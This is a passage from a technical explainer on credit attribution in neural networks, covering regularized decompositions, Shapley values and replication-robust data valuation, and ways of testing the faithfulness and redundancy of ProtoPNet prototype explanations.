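| Ridge, strength 0.1 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Ridge, strength 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Lasso, strength 0.1 | 0.90, 0 | 0, 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Elastic net, both strengths 0.1 | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.15 |

For ridge with strength 0.1, the calculation for the first target is

UᵀU + 0.1I = [1.1, 1; 1, 1.11], Uᵀh = (1, 1), a = (0.11, 0.10) / 0.221 ≈ (0.50, 0.45)

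where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix and 0.221 is its determinant.

Ridge gains this stability by shrinking the weights most in the directions that the units determine least. It keeps a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ₂) of the exact weights along a direction with singular value σ. Here the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07, so ridge with λ₂ = 0.1 keeps 95% along the first direction and 5% along the second. In general, moving the target a distance δ moves the ridge weights by at most δ/(2√λ₂).

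The lost 95% may be important to the network. Ridge reconstructs the two targets as nearly the same point, about (0.950, 0.045) and (0.955, 0.050). If the logit is the first coordinate plus ten times the second, the true logits are 1 and 2, but the ridge contributions sum to 1.40 and 1.46. An analyst who uses ridge should therefore report the difference from the true logit on a separate line, as credit not assigned to any unit.

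The lasso doesn't help here, since it still moves all the credit from one unit to the other. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) finds more generally that the lasso tends to choose only one of several highly correlated variables. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that, under its definition of stability, an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable.

### Choosing the strength and reporting a range

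Trying several penalty strengths and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data, as researchers usually do in regression, doesn't work well for attribution. In the near-duplicate example, exact weights reconstruct every target perfectly, so selecting the strength by reconstruction error would give zero, the least stable option.

A better way to choose the penalty strength is to set limits on the error in the latent vector and in the logit, then use the largest strength that stays within them. A strength chosen for one network needs adjusting before it is used in another. For example, if all latent vectors double in length, the strength has to be four times as large to have the same effect.

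When one set of weights must fit many inputs, an analyst can also refit the weights with the lasso on random subsamples of the inputs and keep the units it selects most often. *Stability Selection* (2008) reports that the results depend very little on the penalty strength. The method doesn't work for a single latent vector, because there is no set of inputs to resample.

Reporting a range of credits is often better than reporting one answer, provided that the analyst states what varies. The range over all exact decompositions shows how much the credits can vary under the chosen units and constraints. Tibshirani's range over lasso solutions is computed for a fixed penalty and strength, so it can be narrow even when the range over exact decompositions is wide. Recomputing the credits at several penalty strengths shows how much they depend on that choice.

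### Whether a unique answer is a correct one

All exact solutions for the weights have the same part perpendicular to the null directions and differ only in the part along them. The minimum-norm solution keeps the shared part and sets the other to zero, so one might argue that it involves no arbitrary choices and contains only what the equations determine.

Epidemiologists encounter this argument when they split disease rates into effects of age, calendar period and birth year. Since birth year equals period minus age, the equations have an exact null direction. A common remedy, the *intrinsic estimator*, selects the solution perpendicular to that direction. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* uses this estimator because it gives a unique solution, and describes the resulting effects as "not dependent on arbitrary classical constraints".

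But setting the undetermined part to zero is also a constraint. *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* writes out this constraint for three age groups, three periods and five birth cohorts. Five of the effects, multiplied by 1, −1, 2, 1 and −1, must sum to zero. These multipliers depend only on the number of categories in the dataset, so they carry no information about mortality. *Age-period-cohort analysis with a constant-relative-variation constraint* describes a second squared penalty for the same model. It also gives a unique answer, but it constrains the trends differently, so the two answers can disagree.

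An example with known credits shows the same problem in an attribution. Suppose a network produces the latent vector (1, 1) by activating A and B once each, so the correct credits for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. With C stored as (1, 1), the minimum-norm rule returns 0.33, 0.67 and 2, and the smallest-absolute-sum rule returns 0, 0 and 3. Each rule gives a unique answer that adds up to the correct total of 3, but both answers are wrong. The second would be right if the network had activated only C. The latent vector would be the same in that case, so we can't use it to decide which rule to trust.

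A unique decomposition is therefore only as credible as the assumptions that made it unique. If an analyst has independent evidence that a network adds a few features and never subtracts any, the results on non-negative weights may identify the features the network used.

A stated convention can be useful even without such evidence. Sometimes there are no true weights to find, because a network explained with SimplEx, for example, never computes a mixture of corpus patients. A fixed rule still lets two analysts get the same numbers from the same network. With ridge, the difference between two inputs' weights also depends only on the difference between their latent vectors, so comparisons are consistent. Analysts can then test whether the credits predict the effects of interventions. A rule that passes is useful for making those predictions, even if other rules fit equally well.

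An analyst should report the result together with the rule and unit lengths that produced it. The analyst can defend saying that C receives two of the three points under the minimum-norm rule, with the units at their original lengths, but the rule alone doesn't justify saying that C caused two-thirds of the prediction.

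## Dividing credit among units that can replace one another

Credit can be unclear even when every unit has a definite weight, because a network's output is not always a sum over its units. If the output is the larger of two units' activations and both equal 1, either unit alone would produce the same output, so each can replace the other.

The common rules for dividing credit give different results in this case, although they all start from the same information. Let v(S) be the output when the units in the set S keep their activations and all others are set to a baseline value, here zero. In the example, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for A alone, B alone, and both together.

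- *Removal* takes one unit out of the full set and credits it with the drop in output. For training examples, this is the leave-one-out effect.
- *Insertion* adds one unit to the empty set and credits it with the rise.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation.
- The *Shapley value* adds the units one at a time, records how much the output changes when a given unit arrives, and averages this change over all possible orders.
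- *Group removal* takes out several units together and credits the drop to the group as a whole.

With n units, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

| Rule | Question it answers | Credit if A = 1, B = 1 | Credit if A = 1, B = 0.6 |
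|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | How much would the output drop if only this unit disappeared? | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Insertion | How much output would this unit produce alone? | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | How does the output respond to a small proportional change in this unit? | Undefined | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | How much does this unit add on average, over all orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
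| Group removal | How much would the output drop if both disappeared? | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |

Two equal units can be added in only two orders. If A is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B is added first, the roles are reversed, so each unit's average contribution is one half. The gradient is undefined in this case because a maximum has no derivative at a tie, so software has to use a convention. If A's value is even slightly higher than B's, the gradient gives A all the credit.

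An analyst who reads a removal score of zero as "unimportant" might delete both units and lose the entire output.

### When concept attributions add up to the output

The rules agree when the output is linear in the units. Kůr and colleagues state this condition more exactly for concept methods, which use an encoder to turn a latent vector into concept activations and a decoder to rebuild the vector from them. The encoder may be nonlinear, but the path from the concept activations through the decoder to the output must be linear, apart from a constant. Logits explained at the last layer meet this condition if the decoder is linear, but probabilities generally don't.

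Kůr and colleagues warn that, even then, the contributions describe a *surrogate*, the network run on the rebuilt latent vector, whose output may differ from the original. They bound the total discrepancy by two terms:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original network's output and the surrogate's. The additivity error is the typical difference between the surrogate's output and the sum of the baseline and the contributions.

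Under the linearity condition, the additivity error is zero, and the reconstruction error limits the fidelity error, as it does for SimplEx. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-50, the fidelity error at the last layer was about a quarter of this limit. For nonlinear decoders, there is a proven bound based on curvature, but in tests it was at least hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it offers little practical assurance.

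When later layers take a maximum, concept scores can fail to add up to the output even if the surrogate's reconstruction is perfect. With A and B as concepts, the output is 1, but the insertion scores sum to 2 and the removal scores sum to 0.

A surrogate can also hide that units are interchangeable. If two neurons always fire together, a single concept can reconstruct both. Removing that concept lowers the output by 1, which is the effect of removing both neurons but not of removing either one alone.

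### Many copies and duplicated training examples

The example extends to k copies, any one of which is enough to produce an output of 1. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write such an output as

v = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) … (1 − z_k)

where each z is 1 if that copy is present and 0 if it is absent. Only the first copy to arrive changes the output, and each copy is first in 1/k of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. Insertion still credits every copy with 1, and removal credits every copy with 0.

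Removing any k − 1 copies also has no effect, so with three copies, an analyst who removes each one and each pair in turn would find no effect. For two copies, the formula expands to z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. Methods that add up fixed scores cannot reproduce the product term, which is an interaction, so Heidari and colleagues fit interactions to the results of retraining.

The same thing happens when a training set contains an image twice. Deleting one copy and retraining changes little because the network still learns from the other, so both copies have leave-one-out effects near zero. The Shapley value gives them equal credit. Their shares match the formula exactly only if training on both copies gives the same result as training on one. Often it doesn't, because a second copy doubles the image's weight in the training loss.

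In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a company that copies an entire training set and submits the copies as its own. They prove that Shapley values assign the copies exactly half of the total, even if the copies add nothing to the model. Equal shares can also be misleading in staged training. In one of their examples, a dataset adds five points of performance in the first stage, and an identical dataset adds one point in the second. If the second dataset would also have added five points on its own, each dataset has a Shapley value of three.

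### What copying does to rankings and payments

Suppose the output is 1 if any copy of A is present, plus 0.4 if another unit, C, is present. With one copy of A, the Shapley values are 1 for A and 0.4 for C. With three copies, each copy of A has a value of one third, so C ranks first, even though removing all the copies would lower the output 2.5 times as much as removing C. Ranking units by the effect of inserting each one alone puts the three copies ahead of C, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone puts the copies in a tie for last.

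Copies also cause problems when analysts use the scores to choose data. With two copies of A, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.5 and C has 0.4. Keeping the two highest-scoring units means keeping both copies, which gives an output of 1, while keeping one copy and C would give 1.4. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) makes the general point that a score can be fair without being good for selection.

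When scores determine payments, people have a reason to copy their data. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example with two sellers who offer identical data. Leave-one-out pays both nothing, although the data may be valuable, while Shapley values give each seller half the payment. But if one seller submits a second copy, that seller's Shapley share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third, even though the model's accuracy doesn't change. The paper therefore proposes a further requirement, *robustness to replication*, under which adding copies can raise a seller's total payment by no more than a small tolerance.

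Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study this problem for outputs with diminishing returns, where a unit adds less when more of the others are present. They compare Shapley values with the *Banzhaf value*, which averages a unit's effect over all sets of other units with equal weight. In their example, there are three units, and one of them adds 3 to the empty set, 2 on average to a set of one and 1 to a set of two. Their formulas give the following totals for that unit and its copies:

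| Copies, including the original | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Removal total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Limit | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The copies' combined Shapley value rises with their number because one of them is more likely to come early in the ordering, when it adds the most. As the number of copies grows, this total approaches the insertion score. The Banzhaf value removes the incentive to copy, but its scores don't have to add up to the output.

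Copying a unit has the opposite effect when units only work together. If the output is 1 only when both A and B are present, each has a Shapley value of one half. Adding a copy of A raises B's value to two thirds, because B completes a pair in every ordering where it isn't first. The two copies of A share the remaining third.

A seller in this position would gain more by splitting A. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, suppose that A's owner submits it as two halves under different names, and that both halves are necessary. Three units are now necessary, so each gets one third, and the owner's total rises from one half to two thirds. So no payment rule can pay every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by using several identities. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley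 Value*, call a similar tactic a "shell company attack" and propose a valuation for groups that resists it.

Burnat and Davidson tested several rules in a simulated market with eight data providers. A provider who duplicated examples and spread them over several identities received 1.74 times the honest payment under Shapley values, 0.70 times under Banzhaf values and 0.35 times under leave-one-out. The leave-one-out results varied widely between runs.

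Their remedy is to group near-identical examples, keep a representative of each group, compute Shapley values for the groups and then divide each group's credit among its owners. This reduced the figure for the duplicating provider to 0.96. A provider who split a dataset into three parts without copying anything still received 1.61 times the honest payment, because the parts can't be linked by similarity. When the definition of similarity was too loose, the method also grouped data from unrelated providers, and the gain from splitting rose to 1.84.

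### The case for Shapley's axioms

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only rule with four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the full output minus the output of the empty set.
- *Symmetry*: two units that have the same effect on every set of other units receive the same credit.
- *Null player*: a unit that never changes the output receives nothing.
- *Linearity*: the credits for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their credits.

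Only one rule satisfies these properties. Suppose an output is 1 if every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Units outside T are null players, so they get no credit. As Sarpong and Commey explain, symmetry and efficiency then give each member of T a credit of 1/|T|. Any v is a constant plus a weighted sum of such outputs, so linearity determines the credit for every other v. The maximum in the opening example is 1 if A is present, plus 1 if B is present, minus 1 if both are. A's credit is therefore 1 + 0 − ½ = ½.

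Symmetry prevents arbitrary choices between interchangeable units. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a rule that adds three variables in one fixed order. The rule is efficient and gives null players nothing, but for an output that depends on all three variables in the same way, it gives all the credit to the last one. Linearity lets an analyst investigate why a network preferred one class to another by subtracting one logit's credits from the other's.

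### Objections to the axioms

Zheng and colleagues object to applying symmetry to originals and copies. They instead average contributions only over orders in which the originals arrive before the copies, so a copy that adds nothing receives no credit. This requires reliable records of which data came first. Two interchangeable neurons usually have no such history, so equal shares are easier to defend for them.

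Linearity also has a less obvious drawback. With n units, v has 2ⁿ values but there are only n credits, so very different sets of outputs can have the same Shapley values. For example, two units that can replace each other receive one half each, and so do two units that need each other. Removing one unit leaves the output unchanged in the first case but eliminates it in the second. An analyst can distinguish the cases by reporting removal and insertion scores alongside the Shapley values.

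*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss of information can make a ranking very poor. Li and colleagues score a ranking by adding units in order and summing the output after each addition, so rankings that put helpful units first score higher. A random search quickly found two output functions of four units whose Shapley rankings were the best possible, but whose sum had the worst possible Shapley ranking. They propose nonlinear rules based on the additive function that best approximates v. These rules still satisfy symmetry, so copies share credit equally.

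Researchers also differ on efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the total being divided. Li and colleagues consider it unnecessary for ranking units. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that it is the one essential axiom for explanations, because it ties the credits to the prediction being explained. These positions are compatible, since a ranking doesn't need a meaningful total.

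The same paper's more serious criticism is that the axioms only cover how to combine the values of v, not how to choose it. If absent units in the opening example have a typical activation of 0.5 instead of zero, the empty set already produces 0.5. The Shapley values of A and B then fall to a quarter each, but both these credits and the original ones satisfy all four axioms.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find a related problem with duplicated input features. Removing one copy and keeping the other creates an input unlike any in the training data, and the network's response to it may be meaningless. Averaging over realistic inputs avoids this but can credit a feature that the network never uses.

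Exact Shapley values usually take too much computation, so analysts tend to sample only some of the orders in which units can be added. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the failure of the axioms under such approximations the greatest unresolved issue in the field. For example, if 100 identical units are added in 100 random orders and only the first unit in each order gets credit, about 37 units would never come first and would get no credit.

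Finally, the analyst has to decide what counts as a separate unit. Kumar and colleagues show that listing a duplicate feature separately changes the credit of the other features, even if the model makes the same predictions on all realistic data. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different credit for a sensitive attribute if only one lists its duplicate. Grouping near-copies before computing credit makes this choice explicit. The analyst can then measure the effect of removing each group and state separately how its members share the credit.

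## Testing the contributions of prototypes

A trained ProtoPNet divides each class score among its prototypes in only one way, but the division can still be misleading. The few prototypes a user sees may not be enough to explain the decision, other weights might fit the training data equally well, and the image region displayed with a prototype may not be what produced its score. An analyst can test for each problem separately.

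### From patches to class scores

In Chen and colleagues' bird classifier, the early layers turn an image into a 7-by-7 grid of latent vectors, or patches. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch. For every prototype, the network carries out four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero.
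3. It keeps only the highest similarity, which is the prototype's activation.
4. It multiplies the activation by the prototype's weight for each class.

The logit for a class is the sum of these products. Because of the logarithm, small distances produce large activations. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head had an activation of 3.954 (a squared distance of about 0.02), and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head had an activation of 1.447 (a squared distance of about 0.31).

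Training has three stages. The first learns the latent space and the prototypes, while the weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for all other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so users can look at the image it came from. The third adjusts only the weights, with a lasso penalty that pushes the weights for other classes toward zero.

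*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguins and royal penguins. The prototypes have names only to make the example readable.

| Prototype | Activation | Credit toward emperor | Credit toward royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 30 | 0 |
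| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | | 47 | 115 |

The network classifies the bird as a royal penguin, and most of the credit goes to the beak.

### Do the displayed prototypes guarantee the decision?

A ProtoPNet explanation usually consists of the k prototypes with the highest activations. If k = 1, the explanation for the penguin is that it has a royal beak, with an activation of 8.

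Soria and colleagues compare this with a second image, whose activations are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal beak is again the top prototype, with the same activation, so the explanation is the same. But the emperor score is now 137 and the royal score still 115, so the network chooses emperor. All the credits toward royal are also identical for the two images. To explain a decision between two classes, an analyst therefore needs the contributions to the difference between their logits. For the first image, these are −10, −30, −2, 80 and 30, a total of 68 in favor of royal.

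An *abductive explanation* is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the prediction, so every input with the same facts gets the same class. Soria and colleagues use facts about the latent representation. In their simplest version, the explanation gives the exact activations of the top k prototypes, which implies that every other activation lies between zero and the lowest one listed.

To check such an explanation, the analyst constructs the worst case for the predicted class against each rival class. Each unlisted activation takes its highest permitted value if it favors the rival and zero if it favors the predicted class. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the explanation guarantees the decision. Otherwise, the analyst adds the next prototype and checks again.

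For the first penguin, the top prototype alone fails the check. The unlisted activations could be as high as 8, which would allow a score of 216 for emperor against 120 for royal. Adding the second prototype, the emperor neck patch, limits the remaining activations to 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor against 95 for royal, so two prototypes are enough. The second prototype is evidence against the prediction, but it has to be included because it limits how much more evidence against the prediction the unlisted prototypes could add.

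Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with 10 prototypes per class, and counted how many prototypes a guarantee required.

| Dataset | Classes | Average, all images | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 200 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Cars | 196 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Flowers | 102 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
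| Pets | 37 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None sampled |

An explanation with 239 prototypes is too large for a person to understand. Soria and colleagues attribute this size to the networks, which need many components to guarantee a decision, and conclude that nearly all the usual ten-prototype explanations are misleading.

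That conclusion is too strong because the check is conservative. It lets the unlisted activations vary independently, even though the worst-case combination may not occur in any real image. A failed check therefore doesn't prove that another image with the same explanation gets a different class. The counts show how many prototypes this method needs, but a more precise method might need fewer.

Two of their other methods use the geometry of the latent space to rule out impossible combinations of distances. One uses the triangle inequality. If a patch is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second, the patch must be fairly far from the second, because the unknown distance lies between the difference and the sum of the two known distances. The other encloses the patch in a sphere that shrinks as the explanation lists more distances. Each item in these explanations compares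 one patch with one prototype, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the counts in the table.

For correct predictions on the bird dataset, the triangle method needed an average of 671 comparisons. The 217 prototypes in the table amount to 10,632 comparisons, because each prototype is compared with 49 patches. For incorrect predictions, the triangle method needed all 98,000 possible comparisons. A very large explanation might therefore be a useful warning that a prediction is wrong, although Soria and colleagues tested this method on only five images per class. They have no results for the sphere method on the larger images because it took more than two days.

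Many newer prototype networks measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine similarity doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but the angle does, so *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) uses the angle instead. If a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity of 0.9 to a second, the patch's similarity to the second must be between 0.62 and 1. The method that lists the top k prototypes doesn't need this change because it doesn't use distances.

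### Are the weights pinned down?

Even if a guarantee holds for one network, other weights may be reasonable too. The *near-optimal set*, or Rashomon set, consists of all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If a prototype's weight varies widely within this set, so does its contribution, and the training data provide little basis for preferring one value to another.

Finding all near-optimal versions of an entire ProtoPNet isn't feasible. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) introduce Proto-RSet, which keeps the early layers and the prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer. Choosing the last layer's weights is then multiclass logistic regression, a convex problem.

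Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss, L*. Close to w*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the loss as

L(w) ≈ L* + g · (w − w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where g is the gradient at w* and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Because w* is the minimum, g is zero. Requiring the loss to be at most L* + τ therefore gives

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2τ

This is an ellipsoid centered on w*. It extends √(2τ/λ) on either side along a direction with curvature λ, so it is long in directions where the loss changes little.

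With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the last layer has 400,000 weights, and H has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues mostly allow each prototype to affect only its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and 4 million entries in H.

Two prototypes are enough to show what the ellipsoid means for credit. Suppose the best weights are 0.6 and 0.6, the tolerance is 0.01, and the curvature matrix is

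H = [1, 0.98; 0.98, 1]

The curvature is 1.98 when both weights rise together and 0.02 when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the ellipse is about ten times as long as it is wide. To remove the first prototype, the analyst sets its weight to zero, a change of −0.6. The loss is then lowest if the second weight rises by 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, to about 1.19. With both changes, the loss rises by ½ × (1 − 0.98²) × 0.6² ≈ 0.007, which is within the tolerance.

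| Change | New weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first prototype and adjust the second | 0, 1.19 | 0.007 |
| Remove the first prototype and leave the second alone | 0, 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Remove both | 0, 0 | 0.71 |

Either prototype can be removed if the other weights are adjusted, but not both. Deleting one without adjusting the other weights raises the loss by 18 times the tolerance (second row), so an analyst who tested it this way would wrongly conclude that the network needs it. In a network with any number of prototypes, the smallest possible rise in loss from removing prototype j is w*ⱼ² / (2(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ). If this exceeds the tolerance, every model in the ellipsoid uses prototype j.

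The ellipsoid also gives a range for any contribution. If s lists the activations of the prototypes of interest for an image, with zeros for all others, their combined contribution to their class can be anywhere within

s · w* ± √(2τ sᵀH⁻¹s)

Suppose both prototypes have an activation of 2. Each then contributes 1.2 at the best weights, but this could be anything from −0.2 to 2.6. Their combined contribution of 2.4 can vary only between 2.1 and 2.7. An analyst should report the combined figure and say that the data don't determine how to divide it. (A ridge penalty would narrow the individual ranges, but only because it favors equal weights.)

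Unlike the ranges that null directions produce for a single latent vector, these ranges can narrow with more training data.

Donnelly and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. When they removed prototype 414 from one of their networks, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two looked fairly different. The curvature matrix explains how this can happen. For two prototypes of the same class, the entry in H is the average over training images of

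sᵢ sⱼ p(1 − p)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are their activations and p is the predicted probability of that class. The entry is large if both prototypes have high activations on the same images, and images that the network is unsure about count the most. The prototypes don't have to look alike. A wing and a tail that usually appear together in photographs can substitute for each other, and the remaining prototype then needs about twice the weight to produce the same score.

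Donnelly and colleagues tested the method more widely on three image datasets and six types of network. Computing the ellipsoid for a trained ProtoPNet took less than 20 minutes in all 18 combinations. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes, one after another, and stopped if they could not remove any more without leaving the near-optimal set. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

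In a second experiment, they added squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different color for each species, so that a network learned to rely on the squares. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove the prototypes that focused on the squares, and the participants removed an average of 80.8 of the 1,509. Setting the weights of these prototypes to zero lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, but choosing new weights from the near-optimal set lowered it by only 0.5, so the prototypes seemed much less important once the other weights could adjust.

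A network can depend on prototypes that look wrong. Donnelly and colleagues trained a network with 21 prototypes to classify skin lesions, and found 10 that either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet indicated that the tenth could not be removed. When the researchers removed it anyway, along with the other nine, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the prototype was important to the network even though a doctor might reasonably distrust it.

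The ellipsoid relies on an approximation that gets worse far from w*, so an analyst should compute the actual loss at the ends of any range that matters. It also covers only networks with the same early layers and prototypes. Retraining from scratch could produce different prototypes, so a narrow range of weights doesn't show that a retrained network would give the same attribution.

### Does the highlighted region matter?

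A prototype's contribution is a number, but users see it next to a highlighted part of the image. If the highlighting is wrong, they may believe that a bird's wing matched the prototype when something else in the photograph produced the similarity.

ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the image, displays it as a heat map, and draws a box around the pixels in the top 5%. This assumes that each cell depends on the part of the image at the same position, but in deep networks a cell can depend on the whole image.

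In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove with a tiny network that the assumption can fail. The input is a 3-by-3 image in which only the top-left pixel is nonzero. The first layer shifts the image down and to the right by one pixel, which moves the signal to the center. The second layer shifts it again and keeps every other pixel, which leaves a 2-by-2 grid with the signal in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

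The proof shows that a heat map can be wrong, but not how often this happens in practice. Two kinds of experiments address that question.

The first test is to remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the prototype's similarity falls. Wolf and colleagues started with the training image that each prototype came from, where the distance to the prototype is zero. They removed pixels in the order given by a heat map and recorded how much the distance grew. They compared ProtoPNet's maps with their own, which approximate each pixel's Shapley value for the distance.

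| Dataset | ProtoPNet's heat maps | Shapley-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

More negative scores are better. The Shapley-based maps scored over 1,000 times better, but the comparison favors them, because Shapley values are designed to measure the effect of replacing pixels. The researchers also used networks without the logarithm in step 2. Even so, the near-zero scores in the first column are a serious problem, because they mean that removing ProtoPNet's highest-ranked pixels hardly affected the match.

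The more faithful maps are also harder to read. They spread over much of the image, including the background, which suggests that a prototype may not represent a single body part. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave open how to make explanations both faithful and understandable.

The second kind of experiment leaves the highlighted region alone and changes everything else. If the similarity depends mainly on that region, it should stay about the same. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) adds noise outside the region and measures the relative change in similarity, so a drop from 4 to 3 counts as 25%. It also records whether the best-matching patch moves.

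Regions were highlighted by tracing each similarity back through the network, without enlarging the grid. The regions were most reliable for PIP-Net, a newer network that learns to assign two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. They were less reliable for the standard ProtoPNet, whose prototypes responded to larger parts of the image than the boxes covered.

An analyst needs both experiments, because a box around the entire image would pass the second, with nothing outside it to change, and a box around only one of several important regions could pass the first. Removing a patch can also fail to lower the activation for a harmless reason, because step 3 keeps only the highest similarity. In the penguin example, the emperor beak prototype has a similarity of 1 to two different patches, so removing either one leaves its activation at 1. The royal beak prototype has similarities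 of 8, 2, 1 and 0. If removing the best patch left the other similarities unchanged, the prototype's activation would fall from 8 to 2 and its contribution from 80 to 20.

Developers can also train networks to pass the second test. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes passing each training image through the network twice, once unchanged and once with everything outside the highlighted region masked. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the two sets of similarities.

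Such tests are still rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only four studies that tested whether explanations were faithful. It recommends testing the link from region to prototype separately from the link from prototype to prediction, because either link can fail while the other holds.

The survey also recommends checking whether explanations help people make decisions, and cites the only such study with clinicians. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a prototype network's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but also seeing its explanations did not significantly reduce the error further.

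### Measuring redundancy

Prototypes of the same class often duplicate one another. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a ProtoPNet in which six of a class's ten prototypes focus on nearly the same wing pattern. Wolf and colleagues found prototypes with identical vectors in their bird and dog networks.

If two prototypes are identical, they always have the same activation, so only the sum of their weights affects the logit. ProtoPNet's training objective doesn't determine how to divide that sum for the prototypes' own class, since its lasso penalty applies only to the weights for other classes. In practice, both weights start at 1 and receive the same updates, so they stay equal. The prototypes get equal credit because of these starting values, and any other division would fit the data just as well.

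Most measures of redundancy compare the image regions that prototypes match. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) do this with the *distinctiveness score* in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They draw a fixed-size box around each prototype's best match. For every pair of boxes in the same class, they divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. The score is 1 minus the average of these ratios. If two of three prototypes have the same box and the third has a box that doesn't overlap it, the average over the three pairs is ⅓ and the score is 67%.

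Prototypes scattered over the background would also score well, so Zhu and colleagues measure how well the highlighted regions together match the outline of the object. Lin and Wright use labeled body parts instead. Their *coverage* measure increases as more prototypes match a part and fewer parts are missed. Their *diversity* measure decreases when prototypes on the same part overlap or when prototypes are spread unevenly across parts.

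None of these measures shows whether one prototype can replace another in the prediction. Prototypes 414 and 415 looked different but were largely interchangeable, but two prototypes on the same wing may respond to different details.

The curvature matrix provides a more direct measure. For prototype j, the analyst can divide the rise in loss after removal with adjustment by the rise without adjustment. The ratio is

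1 / (Hⱼⱼ (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

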